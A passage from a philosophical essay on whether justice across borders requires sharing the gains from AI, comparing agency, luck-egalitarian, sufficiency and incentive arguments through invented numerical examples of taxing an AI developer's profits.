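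She therefore wants separate principles for trade, climate policy and other areas, which would also be easier to apply. Suppose we want to know how long a drug patent should last in poor countries. To apply a worldwide difference principle, we would have to predict how each patent length would affect research, investment, trade and wages, and through them the world's poorest people. It would be much easier to judge whether a patent treaty divides its own burdens and benefits fairly among its members.

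Meckled-Garcia is more pessimistic about trade talks. In his article on the WTO, he describes it as a forum that can help governments reach agreements and settle disputes over them but has no power to direct trade to the people who need it. Each government negotiates for its own economy, and nobody compensates it for a generous concession. He argues that no rule the negotiators could each follow would guarantee everyone a fair result while requiring a fair sacrifice from each of them.

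De Bres can admit that governments bargain selfishly, since she claims only that they could do better. It is harder to say whether many governments together count as an agent. Ronzoni and Valentini, in *Global Justice and the Role of the State*, hold that a group is an agent when it has a procedure for making decisions and some means of carrying them out. They count many states and companies as agents, but not markets, which have rules but no central decision-maker. A round of trade negotiations falls somewhere between a company and a market, because it can produce a decision, but any government can usually prevent one by refusing to sign. Trade negotiators probably don't qualify if the agency argument requires a single agent, but they may qualify for a limited set of rules if, as de Bres thinks, several agents who can coordinate are enough.

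Ronzoni and Valentini add that states themselves have become more fragile as they have grown more dependent on one another. This could be a problem for Meckled-Garcia. If A cannot tax the developer heavily without driving it abroad, then A cannot fully control shares within its own borders. No existing state meets his condition perfectly, so he needs to say how much control is enough. The lower he sets the standard for states, the harder it becomes to deny that a group of cooperating governments meets it too.

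### A duty to build the missing institution

If no agent is able to deliver justice, perhaps people should create one, as the town in Abizadeh's example should find or build a courtroom. Rawls thought everyone has a natural duty to "further just arrangements not yet established", whether or not they have promised to.

*Natural Duties of Justice in a World of States* answers that this, too, assumes justice is a goal. If a fair worldwide distribution is something to bring about, we have reason to build whatever will achieve it. But if justice concerns how institutions treat those they govern, then without a common institution there is no unfair treatment of this kind for a new one to correct.

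A family roughly illustrates the difference. Parents should divide their time and money fairly among their children. An orphan next door has no claim to an equal share, and the parents don't have to adopt her to give her one, though they should certainly feed her if she is hungry. The comparison is less convincing if the family has been renting out the orphan's garden and keeping the proceeds. They and the orphan then already have a relationship to put right, and a common authority might be the best way to do it. The reply therefore works best where people have little to do with one another, but D already shares rules on trade and patents with A.

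Valentini's doubts about the duty would remain even if Meckled-Garcia were wrong about the nature of justice. She argues that people owe only their fair share of the work of reform, and not even that when it would clearly be pointless because too few others will do theirs. In her example, John, a shopkeeper in Britain, could delay refurbishing his shop and give the money to a campaign for a fairer welfare system. He can be almost certain that the campaign will fail, because 70% of the population will do nothing, so in her view justice does not require him to contribute.

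This has the unwelcome result that the duty gets weaker as more people ignore it. Valentini softens this result in several ways. John must be nearly certain that his effort would be useless, and he should usually signal that he is willing to cooperate, so that willing people don't all hold back because each expects the others to. Since he doesn't have to contribute to reform, he can also give more money to people in need. But on her account this giving is a duty of beneficence, so nobody can demand the money as a right.

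If we apply her reasoning to AI, A's duty to help set up an international fund would depend heavily on what other governments were likely to do. A could not excuse itself merely by predicting that they would refuse. It would have more reason than most states to make an offer, because it is one of the few whose participation might decide whether the fund succeeded. If the others then rejected the offer, A might still owe the resident of D help, but not the share the fund would have paid her.

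### Judging the world and telling someone what to do

Much of this dispute may come from two senses of "requires", which Southwood and Goodin distinguish in *Two kinds of requirements of justice*. Health requires enough oxygen in the blood in the sense that nobody is healthy without it, while the law requires people to pay their taxes in the sense that it demands this of them. Only a demand has to be addressed to someone, and only someone who ignores a demand has done wrong.

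"Justice requires that the gains from AI benefit the world's worst-off people" could mean either that the world is not just unless they benefit or that somebody must see to it that they do. Southwood and Goodin warn against inferring one from the other without further argument. In an example they take from the philosopher David Estlund, a deeply racist population would start a civil war if its government introduced equal civil rights, and the war would leave the minority with fewer rights than before. The society is plainly unjust without equal rights, but it seems wrong to say that justice demands that its government introduce them now, when doing so would make things much more unjust.

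The same distinction applies where an agent is missing. Even if nobody can carry out a worldwide difference principle, it does not follow that the present distribution is just. Valentini similarly holds that worldwide principles may help us judge the world unjust without telling us who is responsible. So even if no one is violating a demand, Meckled-Garcia could be wrong to conclude that there is no injustice. He would reply that a verdict of injustice makes no sense without an institution whose conduct it describes, but that reply depends on his view of justice as treatment, which the need for an addressee does not establish.

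This helps outsiders less than they might hope. The resident of D could show that the world is unjust and still have no claim against anyone, because she would not have shown that A or anyone else was wronging her.

Southwood and Goodin also discuss steps that help only in combination. In one of their cases, a patriarchal state would not enforce a law against domestic violence, and passing it without enforcement would lead to more violence. Justice may require that the state pass and enforce the law, but not that it pass the law without enforcing it. A tax on AI could be similar. If A alone taxed the developer heavily to pay for a fund for poorer countries, the developer might move to a state that shared nothing. Justice might then require a joint tax from several states without requiring A to go first.

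### A developer as rich as a state

A developer with a profit of $81 billion a year would make about as much as Anthropic's entire annualized revenue now, and more than many governments collect. Meckled-Garcia and de Bres wrote before any AI developer was close to earning that much, so applying their conditions to a developer is an inference from their work.

The developer would easily qualify as an agent in Ronzoni and Valentini's sense, since it has a board that makes decisions and staff who carry them out. It would also be unified, the first of de Bres's three features. It would not be supreme, because A could tax it, break it up or forbid it to serve a particular country, as export controls show. Nor would it be comprehensive, because it sets its own prices and pay but has no say over land, inheritance or wages in D.

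Suppose the developer gives $1,000 a year to each of D's 10 million people, or $10 billion in total. If housing is scarce, landlords may raise rents and take $600 of each tenant's payment. D's government could tax the landlords or allow more building, but the developer could only change the size of its payments or who receives them. The payments would greatly improve the lives of many poor people, and anyone who judges by outcomes would want to count that. But the developer, however rich, could not keep shares in D fair in the way the agency argument requires.

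The developer's lack of authority is a separate problem. If it gained control of rents and wages in D, perhaps because every bank and business there depended on its models, people in D could reasonably ask who had given it the right. A promise in its charter to benefit humanity would not give it that right. So Meckled-Garcia would probably say that capacity without authority is not enough. In her work on agents of justice, Onora O'Neill raises the broader question of what companies should do where states are weak.

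Meckled-Garcia says, however, that a government owes a duty of care to the people over whom it exercises political power. If the developer took over D's courts and tax offices after a collapse, it would be exercising such power, rightly or not. It would be strange if having no right to rule freed the developer from the duty. The sensible way to read him is that the developer would owe the people of D equal concern for as long as it ruled them, and would also owe them the return of their government.

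A's government is a more promising candidate, and AI makes the agency argument harder to defend here than in the case of the developer. A worldwide principle covering all wealth would need the cooperation of nearly every state. The gains from AI, by contrast, come largely from a few companies, and one or two governments have full authority to tax them. A could tax the developer now and send the money to D. It could not control how landlords in D responded, but it could do more than anyone else to increase what the poorest people there receive.

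Meckled-Garcia can still deny that A owes them this as a fair share, since A does not govern them. But his argument then depends less on incapacity than on the claim that only those who govern people must be concerned with their relative shares. That claim is close to what Blake and Nagel believe and needs the same sort of defense.

### An international authority for AI

In an article on international law, Meckled-Garcia gives reasons to doubt that a treaty body would have the authority that a company lacks. States make treaties by consent, and the International Court of Justice can hear cases only between states, and only with their consent. Under a 1966 treaty, rich countries should help poorer ones secure economic and social rights, and he considers a proposal to use the court to make them pay when they fail to do so. The treaty does not say how much each country must contribute. He argues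 that setting and imposing the amounts would require a kind of governing body that the treaty does not create. A treaty that merely required its members to share the benefits of AI would have the same gap.

A global authority could deliver a share of the gains if it licensed every large training run in the world, charged developers 10% of their revenue and decided who received the money. At the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $150 billion a year, it would collect $15 billion a year. Divided equally among everyone alive, that is less than $2 each. If the authority paid only the tenth of humanity living on less than $3 a day, they would get about $18 each.

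By de Bres's standard, such an authority could probably be the agent for a principle about AI, because the task would match its powers. But its officials would soon find it hard to treat the gains from AI separately from other inequalities. An equal division would give as much to a rich person in an oil state as to the resident of D. If they favored the resident of D because she is poor, they would be using AI revenue to correct inequalities that AI had not caused, and they would need a wider principle to decide how far to go.

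Meckled-Garcia would require an authority with more than the power to collect a levy. If A could leave the treaty whenever the charge became expensive, the authority would be just another forum. If A could not leave, the authority would be supreme in its own field, but it still could not adjust property law, schooling or the other taxes people pay. It therefore could not apply the difference principle worldwide, and on his argument the resident of D would have no claim to have it applied that way.

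She might have a narrower claim. An authority that could forbid a university in D from training a model would be deciding what people there may do, and on Meckled-Garcia's own view it would seem to owe them equal concern within the area it controlled. He could object that a treaty body governs states, and that only D's government governs her. That objection would be less plausible if the authority sent its own inspectors into the university and fined the people working there. Governments that created such a body only to control dangerous systems might therefore also give outsiders a claim on the benefits of safe ones.

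## Justice judged by how people fare

On an outcome-focused view, the resident of D would have a claim even if nobody ever created an international authority for AI. She and the citizen of A may be equally able and hard-working, yet the citizen can expect to live longer and earn many times as much. On this view, that is unjust whether or not a treaty, a market or a shared law connects them. But people who hold this view disagree about what distribution would be just, and the size of her claim depends on the answer.

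### Equality, priority, sufficiency and luck

Someone who values equality thinks it bad in itself that some people have less than others. Supporters of priority to the worse off think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but they do not object to inequality in itself. On their view, a small payment to the resident of D would be urgent because she has very little, and it would be just as urgent if everyone else had equally little.

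Sufficiency is the view that everyone should have enough, and that inequalities among people who have enough are not a matter of justice. Tan (2011), in *Luck, institutions, and global distributive justice*, points out that some supporters set the threshold at basic needs, while Rawls set it at whatever a society needs to sustain decent institutions. Luck egalitarianism is the view that nobody should be worse off than others because of bad luck, but that people may be worse off because of their own choices.

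A theory can combine these ideas. Rawls's difference principle favors the worst-off, but he also started from an equal division and thought that any departure from it had to be justified to those who ended up with least. Barry and Valentini count him as an egalitarian for this reason. They would not call someone an egalitarian who only wanted the worst-off to have as much as possible, because that person sets no limit on how much more the rich may have.

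### The accident of birthplace

The birthplace argument starts from Pogge's comparison of nationality with race and class, none of which people earn. Simon Caney's *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005) defends a more general claim, that the standard arguments for distributive justice within a state support distributive justice everywhere. If the cleaner in A deserves a fair share because she is a person with needs and plans, the resident of D deserves one for the same reason.

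Blake and Freeman could reply that they based the cleaner's share on the law she lives under or the economy she works in, not on features she shares with everyone. Caney tries to show that such connections are irrelevant with an example of two economies that have no contact, one rich and the other very poor. He compares two people, one from each, with the same abilities and needs. The person in the rich economy receives far more, but Caney can find nothing about her that would entitle her to it, since she is luckier but no more gifted, hard-working or needy.

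The example also counts against some of Caney's allies, such as Darrel Moellendorf, who thinks principles of justice apply across borders, but only among people who already share an economy. Moellendorf argues that place of birth is morally arbitrary and should not affect anyone's opportunities. Caney replies that the economic system someone is born into is just as arbitrary. If it is unfair for the resident of D to have less because she was born there, it is also unfair for her to have less because D happens not to trade with A.

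This is a convincing reply to anyone who starts from the arbitrariness of birth, but Blake does not start there. He can agree that the person in the prosperous system has no special merit and still say that she has a claim on the people who govern her, as a child has a claim on her own parents without deserving care more than other children do. Caney himself separates why a person is entitled to something from why someone else must provide it, and his example is mostly about entitlement. But the comparison with parents also raises a problem for defenders of borders. We let parents favor their own children partly because we expect every child to have someone responsible for her, and many people in D have no state that could do for them what A does for its citizens.

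Simon Caney justifies principles of justice without regard to the social practices they will govern, but he also endorses reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Culp (2016), in *Critical Remarks on Simon Caney's Humanity-Centered Approach to Global Justice*, argues that nobody who uses this method can separate a principle's justification from its application. If so, our reaction to two imaginary economies is only part of the evidence, and we should also consider how the principle would affect real taxes and governments.

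Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base their argument on existing inequalities. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before her fifth birthday as one born in a high-income country. Where output per person is below $1,000 a year, it is almost impossible to earn the average income of a rich country. They conclude that very fortunate people have a responsibility to make the world fairer. They think this responsibility extends to the benefits of AI because earlier general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, strongly influenced which countries prospered.

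Unlike their arguments from inherited knowledge and the world economy, this one doesn't depend on how the inequality came about. It also supports claims beyond basic needs, because the unfairness remains after everyone's basic needs are met. But it is less clear why the remedy should involve AI. If the resident of D has unfair prospects, A could send her money from a land tax. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that technology is an especially powerful way to change people's opportunities, and that large transfers of money are not happening. They also suggest that having what others have can be part of equal standing. Adam Smith noted that people in eighteenth-century Britain needed a linen shirt and leather shoes to meet others on equal terms.

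These are reasons to use AI where it works well. Someone who judged by outcomes would have to prefer the land tax if it did more for the resident of D. This argument therefore gives the resident a claim on the wealth of fortunate people generally, which includes the gains from AI.

David Miller, one of the main critics of global equality, thinks the birthplace argument has a gap, hidden by two meanings of the word "arbitrary". *In Defence of Cosmopolitanism* (Knight 2011) explains that we might call a fact about someone arbitrary because she isn't responsible for it, or because it is no reason to treat her differently. Someone born with a disability isn't responsible for it, yet nearly everyone thinks she should receive extra resources. Nationality might also be an unchosen fact that justifies different treatment.

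Knight replies that the argument should be about disadvantage, not treatment. We give a disabled person extra resources so that she will not be worse off than others. Reserving the gains from AI for people born in A has the opposite effect and leaves others worse off because of something they did not choose. This answers Miller's example, but Knight's argument also depends on the premise that racial and sexual discrimination is wrong because people are not responsible for their race or sex. It may be wrong for another reason, for example because it treats some people as inferiors. People can choose their religion, yet it would still be wrong to pay Catholics less. Knight says that a belief should affect someone's share only through what they do because of it, such as working fewer hours. That rule is sensible, but a person can condemn discrimination without accepting that every unchosen disadvantage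 is unjust.

### Tan on luck and institutions

Being plain, clumsy or slightly short-sighted is bad luck too. Elizabeth Anderson and other critics say that luck egalitarians would have to compensate people for all of it, even by providing free cosmetic surgery. Tan avoids this by separating the ground of justice from its site. The ground is luck, because nobody should have less than others because of facts beyond their control. The site is institutions, meaning laws, markets and established social practices. Tan holds that natural facts are neither just nor unjust in themselves, and that injustice arises when institutions turn them into advantages for some people and disadvantages for others.

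His example is a person born south of the Rio Grande. If anyone could live anywhere and use any land, her birthplace would not matter for justice. It matters because immigration law stops her from moving north and because international law gives each state control of the resources in its territory. Similarly, company law, patent treaties and border controls help to make being born in D a disadvantage. Being born there does not by itself prevent anyone from benefiting from the developer's models.

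Tan also limits the principle to shares above what people need for a minimally decent life. Below that level, humanitarian duties take over. If the resident of D had gambled away her savings and was starving, A could not use luck egalitarianism as an excuse to let her starve. The principle applies to institutions, so it also leaves people some freedom in their private lives. Nath's *Against Institutional Luck Egalitarianism* gives the example of a father who spends hours every evening coaching his daughter at tennis. Her teammates are unlucky to have no such father, but on Tan's view he does them no injustice. The principle gives a reason to care about equality but does not determine exact shares, so someone who accepts it must still work out what equality requires.

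Tan's view therefore only partly matches Caney's. In the example of two systems without contact, no institution has turned one person's luck into another's disadvantage, so Tan's theory gives the poorer person no claim to a comparative share. But *Justice, Institutions, and Luck* (Tan 2012) argues that in the actual world, duties of distributive justice hold between individuals across borders.

One might object that sharing institutions with anyone rich is also a matter of luck. Tan replies that this confuses the conditions in which questions of justice arise with what justice then requires. His position is consistent, but it loses some of the birthplace argument's appeal, because Caney can still ask why bad luck should count only when an institution has made use of it. Tan's best answer is probably that institutions, unlike poor soil, are things people impose on one another and can change.

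Nath also objects that Tan never makes clear when an institution has produced an inequality. In one of Tan's cases, two communities live along a river, and the one upstream stretches a net across it, leaving fewer fish for the other. Tan considers this unjust, so he must count the upstream community's arrangement as an institution. But then the customs that make handsome people popular would seem to count too, which would bring back the claim to cosmetic surgery. A stricter definition would exclude both those customs and the net. Stark similarly argues in *Luck, Nature and Institutions* that Tan's view has two fatal ambiguities.

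The difficulty is less serious for AI than for fish or good looks, because shares, patents and export licenses are institutions by any definition. It would still matter in marginal cases, such as a model that works badly in D's main language because few people have written in it. Nobody designed that disadvantage, though the developer's choice of training data may have made it worse.

### Dividing a gain of 100

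We can compare the standards using invented numbers. Suppose the citizen of A has 50 units, the data worker 10, the resident of C 8 and the resident of D 4, and the developer's owners gain 100. We ignore what the owners already had and assume at first that transferring the gain does not reduce it.

Under strict equality, the four people's 72 units and the owners' 100 make 172, or 43 each. The citizen has to give up 7.

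Suppose that we may use only the gain, and always give the next unit to whoever has least. The resident of D receives 4 units, which brings her level with the resident of C. Those two then rise together to 10, and after that all three outsiders rise together. When the gain runs out, the outsiders have about 40.7 each and the citizen still has 50. If we could also use the citizen's holdings, everyone would end with 43 under this rule, as under strict equality.

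A floor of 20 requires much less. The data worker needs 10 units to reach it, the resident of C 12 and the resident of D 16, so the total is 38 and the owners keep 62.

A luck egalitarian would first need to know what caused the differences. If the data worker earned 2 of her 10 units by choosing to work longer hours, and everything else was luck, she would end up with 44.5 units and the others with 42.5 each.

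Taxing the gain might make it smaller, because investors would put in less money or the developer would move abroad. Let *t* be the tax rate, from 0 for no tax to 1 for a tax that takes everything, and suppose the gain shrinks to 100(1 − *t*²). The revenue is the tax rate times the gain that remains:

*R* = 100*t*(1 − *t*²) = 100(*t* − *t*³)

Revenue rises with the tax rate until its rate of change, 100(1 − 3*t*²), reaches zero at *t* = 1/√3, or about 0.58, and then falls. At that rate, the gain shrinks to 66.7 and the tax raises about 38.5. Added to the 22 units that the three outsiders already have, this gives them about 20.2 each.

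| Rule | Citizen | Each outsider | Owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality, gain fixed | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| Worst-off first, gain fixed | 50 | 40.7 | 0 |
| Floor of 20, gain fixed | 50 | 20 | 62 |
| Worst-off first, gain shrinks | 50 | 20.2 | 28.2 |
| Floor of 20, gain shrinks | 50 | 20 | 34.6 |

When the gain is fixed, outsiders get about twice as much under the worst-off rule as under the floor. When taxing the gain shrinks it, the two rules give outsiders nearly the same amount, because the floor costs 38 and no tax can raise more than 38.5. People who disagree about whether inequality matters could then support almost the same policy.

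They would still disagree about the last step. Raising each outsider from 20 to 20.2 requires raising the tax rate from about 0.52 to 0.58. The owners lose more than 6 units, while the three outsiders gain about half a unit between them. Someone who gives the outsiders priority, but not absolute priority, might reject that trade. If a unit for an outsider counts twice as much as a unit for an owner, the best tax rate is one third, and the outsiders end up with about 17.2 each.

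The near match depends on the numbers. A floor of 10 would cost only 8, and a tax of about 8% would pay for it. A floor of 30 would cost 68, more than any tax could raise. But the example shows that the practical importance of the dispute depends partly on how much taxes reduce the gain. If they barely reduce it, it matters a great deal to an outsider whether justice requires equality or only a floor. If they reduce it quickly, there may be little left to redistribute once everyone has enough.

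### Levelling down

With a tax rate of 1, the gain in the example disappears. If the four people then divided their own 72 units equally, each would have 18, and both they and the owners would be worse off than under the floor. Derek Parfit called the general problem the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then making the rich poorer is good in one respect, even when it helps nobody.

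For example, suppose hospitals in D cannot run an AI diagnostic model because they have no reliable electricity. Switching the model off in A would make the two countries more equal, but patients in A would die.

Larry Temkin and other egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several. On their view, switching off the model would be better in one respect but much worse overall, so nobody should do it. Many people don't see how it would be better in any respect. They can support priority instead, which never favors taking a benefit away unless someone worse off gains from it. But then they cannot object to the gap itself. If the owners became a thousand times richer and the resident of D slightly richer, a supporter of priority could complain only that someone might have done more for her. If the owners' wealth also gave them power over other people, a supporter could object to that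 power separately.

### Islands, aliens and bad luck

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined ten Robinson Crusoes who work alone on separate islands for two years and then discover one another by radio. Some have much more than others, and they could ship goods between the islands. Nozick thought those with less clearly had no claim of justice on what the others had produced.

The example seems convincing partly because we picture each castaway living on what he made himself. If two of them worked equally hard but one had fertile soil and the other had rocks, it is less obvious that the lucky one is entitled to his whole harvest, and Caney would presumably say he isn't.

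Tan considers a similar case, in which people on Earth discover aliens who live decently but are poorer because their planet has fewer resources. It may seem absurd that we would owe them equality. Tan suggests that we might be wrong about this, or that we might really be objecting to taking on new duties while neglecting our existing ones on Earth. His main reply is that his theory does not require us to share with the aliens, because no common institution has put them at a disadvantage. They would have a claim if a galactic law forbade them to enter Earth without our consent or to redirect the sun's energy for their own use.

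Border controls and patents put the resident of D in much the same position as the aliens under galactic law. Nozick's islands are therefore a serious problem for Caney's theory, which covers people with no connection at all, but not for the resident's claim under Tan's theory.

Others object that no one is responsible for where a person is born, so she has no one to complain about. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some people believe we have duties only to people we have wronged or share institutions with. They reply that fairness matters in ordinary moral life, and that there are weighty reasons to prefer fairer outcomes.

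Our everyday moral judgments give them mixed support. If two strangers are sheltering in a mountain hut and the wind has blown away one woman's food, most of us think the other should share hers, though nobody is to blame. But if both had plenty to eat and one had lost only her chocolate, few of us would say that justice required the other to give up half of her own chocolate. We may be responding to need more than to unfairness. That would still support the claims of many people in D today, but not a claim to equality once they had enough.

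New wealth also differs from birth because legislators in A decide who owns the gains from AI, and could decide differently, whereas nobody decided that the resident of D would be born there. Caney thinks that anyone who values institutions for their effects on people's lives should accept that outsiders who can affect those lives have duties too. But this again raises the question of whether failing to benefit someone counts as doing something to her.

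### Whether anyone may enforce equality

Valentini, in *Cosmopolitan Justice and Rightful Enforceability*, allows that people may favor global equality but denies that justice demands it. She holds that claims of justice are rightfully enforceable. For example, if a shop manager refuses to hand over a clock that Alfred has bought, the police may force the manager to give it to him. Janice ought to comfort a close friend whose boyfriend has left her, but nobody may force her to. Valentini then imagines that only a worldwide dictatorship of enlightened egalitarians could bring about global equality. If justice simply required equality, she argues, it would require us to set up the dictatorship.

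Valentini argues that people who respect one another as equals can reasonably disagree about fair shares. Some favor equal shares, some want resources to go to those who need them most, and others accept whatever results from free exchange. But none of them can reasonably deny that everyone has rights to life, freedom of movement and basic material resources. Enforcing those rights is therefore compatible with equal respect, but imposing one disputed theory of what people should have beyond them is not. She wants people to settle the rest through fair, broadly democratic procedures in which everyone has a roughly equal say.

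Tan (2006), in *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries*, distinguishes what justice demands from how people enforce it. Rich countries might have a duty of justice to spend 0.7% of their output on development aid even though nobody can make them pay. This is a good answer to someone who thinks justice requires an enforcer, but it does not answer Valentini, who accepts that people can have enforceable claims when nobody is available to enforce them. She objects that enforcing global equality would be wrong, even if someone could do it.

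Defenders of global equality have a stronger reply, which is that people within A disagree about equality too. By Valentini's reasoning, the cleaner has no claim of justice to an equal share until a fair vote gives her one. Valentini's view is therefore little help to someone who wants equality for citizens and only a floor for everyone else. It also puts the owners' position in doubt, because when A protects their right to keep the gain, it enforces a theory of property that people reasonably dispute and that outsiders had no vote on. Valentini herself says that if we are silent about shares above the level of basic rights, we leave them to arbitrary power.

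In the worked example, the floor might count as a basic right if a decent life required 20 units. A fair procedure would then decide who received the rest of the gain, and three of the four voters would live outside A. No existing institution could hold such a vote, and Valentini does not predict its result. But a right to an equal say could be worth more to the resident of D than a philosopher's conclusion that she should have 43 units.

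Caney's own proposals are close to this. Valentini quotes his call for institutions above the state that would protect basic rights and mediate fairly between rival ideals of world order. He could reply that equal shares are one part of justice and fair procedures another. She finds that reply plausible, but thinks egalitarians who make it must explain what to do when a fair vote goes against equality.

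### National responsibility

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls describes two countries that begin with the same wealth and population. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely, rural life. Decades later, the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first country for the benefit of the second, since both had chosen freely. David Miller develops this idea in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), arguing that nations can be collectively responsible for what they do and for how well off they are. If governments equalised incomes between countries whatever each had done, a nation would gain little by saving. Luck egalitarians should take this argument seriously, because they expect individuals to bear the consequences of their own choices.

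But a person may have had no part in her nation's choices. The resident of D may have voted against the government that neglected her school, or may not have been born yet. For her, the decisions of earlier generations are as much a matter of luck as the soil. Miller can answer that people inherit their nation's successes as well as its failures, and that those who built A's universities hoped their descendants would benefit. This may be a reason for A's children to have something extra, but it is hard to believe that it justifies 50 units for one child and 4 for another.

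People also need real alternatives before we can hold them responsible for their choices. D could hardly have built a leading AI developer with the money it had, and C cannot buy advanced chips because A forbids the sale. If C had turned down an offer of chips and spent the money on a new capital city, its people would have a weaker complaint, though its children would still have had no part in the decision. So national responsibility can reduce an outsider's claim, but only to the extent that the inequality comes from decisions that she shared in and that could have gone differently. Nobody can reliably measure how much of the inequality comes from such decisions, but the amount is probably small for a poor person under a government she cannot vote out.

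Miller argues separately that members of a nation have special obligations to one another. Knight replies that, to defeat global equality, such obligations would have to be basic, and not just a convenient way of dividing up duties we have to everyone. They would also have to be obligations of justice, take precedence over duties to outsiders, and be large enough to conflict with those duties. The requirement of precedence seems the hardest to meet. A mother may pay for her daughter's piano lessons and not a stranger's, but not with money she owes the stranger. Likewise, A's citizens may favor one another with what is theirs, but the dispute is about how much of the gain is theirs.

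### Effort and risk

The developer's staff and owners may say they deserve the gain because they worked for it and risked their money. Luck egalitarians cannot dismiss this, since they accept inequalities that come from effort and choice.

Effort alone is unlikely to justify most of the gain. An engineer may work sixty hours a week, but some data workers reportedly work longer shifts for far less pay. The engineer's hour is worth more to the developer partly because of her talent, her education and her having grown up where AI companies hire people, none of which she earned entirely by herself. Luck also plays a part in discovery. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention penicillin, which came from a stray Petri dish, and X-rays, which a scientist noticed because a screen glowed. Nobody can know in advance which line of research will succeed, so two teams that work equally hard may end up with very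 different rewards.

Risk gives the owners a stronger argument. Suppose they invested 3 units when the developer had a one in ten chance of success, and they would lose everything if it failed. They would need to receive 30 if it succeeded to break even on average. A reasonable reward would be higher than that, but they would need a further argument to claim the whole 100. If the gain is fixed, a floor of 20 for the outsiders still leaves the owners with 62.

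Ronald Dworkin gave one such argument by distinguishing option luck, the result of gambles people choose to take, from brute luck, which they cannot avoid. He thought that people should generally keep their gains and bear their losses from gambles open to everyone on fair terms. On this view, the owners might keep their winnings even if a much smaller prize would have attracted them. But the resident of D, with 4 units to live on, could not have bought a stake in the developer, so the gamble was not open to her and her exclusion from the winnings is a matter of brute luck.

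Saying that investors deserve their gain is different from saying that they need it as an incentive. The worked example already allows for incentives, since the gain shrinks as the tax rate rises. If the owners deserve the full 100, a tax wrongs them even if they would have built the same models despite it. But if they only need an incentive, they have no complaint about a tax on any gain beyond what the incentive requires, and the outsiders' claims can be met from that excess.

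## Whether AI companies themselves have duties of justice

A's government could tax away whatever money the developer's owners do not need as an incentive. If it chooses not to, the owners and staff would lawfully keep that money. If the resident of D has a claim of justice on part of it, whether she holds that claim against the developer and its staff or only against A is a question about the site of justice.

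### Rawls's division of labor

Rawls relied on institutions to make sure people deal with each other under fair conditions, and left people and companies free to pursue their own aims within the rules. Philosophers call this the division of moral labor. Gabriel notes that this freedom matters in a society whose members have different goals.

On this view, the developer may charge whatever price is most profitable, provided it obeys the law, pays its taxes and keeps its contracts. It also shares everyone's duty to support just institutions, and would neglect that duty if it paid lobbyists to block a fair tax.

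The division makes sense only if institutions do their part. A football player can try to win without worrying about fairness because a referee enforces the rules. The tax system may do this job reasonably well within A, but no institution does it between A and D. The developer therefore cannot tell the resident of D that someone else is looking after fairness.

### Cohen's argument from incentives

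G. A. Cohen thought the division was too lenient even in a society with just laws. In *Where the action is* (1997), he argued that principles of distributive justice also apply to the choices the law leaves open to people.

Cohen's best-known argument concerns the difference principle, which allows an engineer to earn $1 million if her high pay makes the worst-off people better off. Suppose she would be willing to do the same work for $300,000, but tells the developer that she will work less hard unless it pays her $1 million. The extra $700,000 is then necessary only because she insists on it. To justify it to the cleaner in A, she would have to say that she could do the same work for less but chooses not to. Cohen thought that someone who sincerely accepted the difference principle, as Rawls assumed citizens of a just society would, could not say this with a clear conscience.

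In an earlier lecture, he compared such a person to a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that this child will go home only if her parents pay, and that they should therefore pay. The parents may have good reason to accept the argument, but the kidnapper cannot decently offer it, since he is the one who makes its second premise true. The engineer resembles the kidnapper only in citing their own unwillingness as if they could not change it.

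Cohen allowed exceptions. Extra pay for unusually unpleasant work is fair because it makes up for a burden, and people may favor their own interests to a reasonable extent. These exceptions would not cover most of the money AI staff now make. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's employees will become millionaires as they sell their stock. Some of this money rewards risk, because early employees could not know what their shares would be worth. But it is hard to believe that an engineer needs millions of dollars to be able to do her job.

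Telling her to accept less would not get any money to the cleaner or the resident of D. If she worked for $300,000, the other $700,000 would stay with the developer and so belong to its shareholders, many of them richer than she is. She would do more for the cleaner and the resident by taking the stock and giving it away. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a program for doing this, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. An engineer who gave away $700,000 in stock could therefore move as much as $2.8 million to charity.

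Cohen was writing about people in one society. To extend his argument to the resident of D, we also need a principle that applies across borders.

His second argument for this conclusion concerns what the basic structure includes. If it includes only rules that courts enforce, it leaves out customs, such as who looks after children, that affect people's lives as much as many laws do. If it includes everything with large effects on people's shares, it includes those customs too, and a custom exists only because people keep acting in a certain way. No law requires AI companies to pay staff in stock, yet this practice has largely determined which of their workers became rich.

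In *The Domain of Distributive Justice*, Macleod (2012) thinks Rawls and Cohen disagree less than they seem to. Some passages in Rawls favor the wider account of the basic structure. Macleod also recalls that Cohen, a few months before he died in 2009, agreed that he considered judgments about outcomes more fundamental than judgments about rules. Cohen also accepted that his dispute with Rawls would be less sharp if Rawls's principles applied first to the situations that institutions bring about. Whether companies have duties of justice may therefore depend on the older question of whether justice is fundamentally about outcomes. If a distribution can be unjust in itself, anyone able to improve it has some reason to do so. But if justice is about how those in authority treat the people under them, as Meckled-Garcia thinks, a company without authority has no such reason.

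### One set of principles or two

Liam Murphy reached a conclusion like Cohen's with a different argument. In *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (1998), he rejected the view that different basic principles apply to institutions and to people's conduct. If a tax law is just because it helps the worst-off, he saw no reason for people to care about them only when voting on taxes. Murphy agreed that institutions usually advance justice better than individuals can, but he regarded them as a means and thought people should use other means when those work better.

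The difference shows when institutions are unjust. Suppose the developer is willing to spend $1 billion on people in D. It could campaign for A to set up an international fund, which A's legislature will almost certainly reject, or it could build clinics. Someone who thinks justice is only about institutions has to say that justice favors the campaign even if the clinics would do far more good, an implication Murphy found hard to believe.

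His opponents can reply that a humanitarian duty also favors building the clinics. The two sides would then agree on what the developer should do until people in D had enough. After that, only Murphy could still say that the developer had reasons of justice to share more.

On Murphy's view, a company doesn't have to apply the difference principle every time it sets a price, because the company can't foresee how each price would affect the world's poorest people. Murphy takes this as a reason for the company to do things whose effects it can foresee, such as paying for vaccines.

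### Companies and the basic structure

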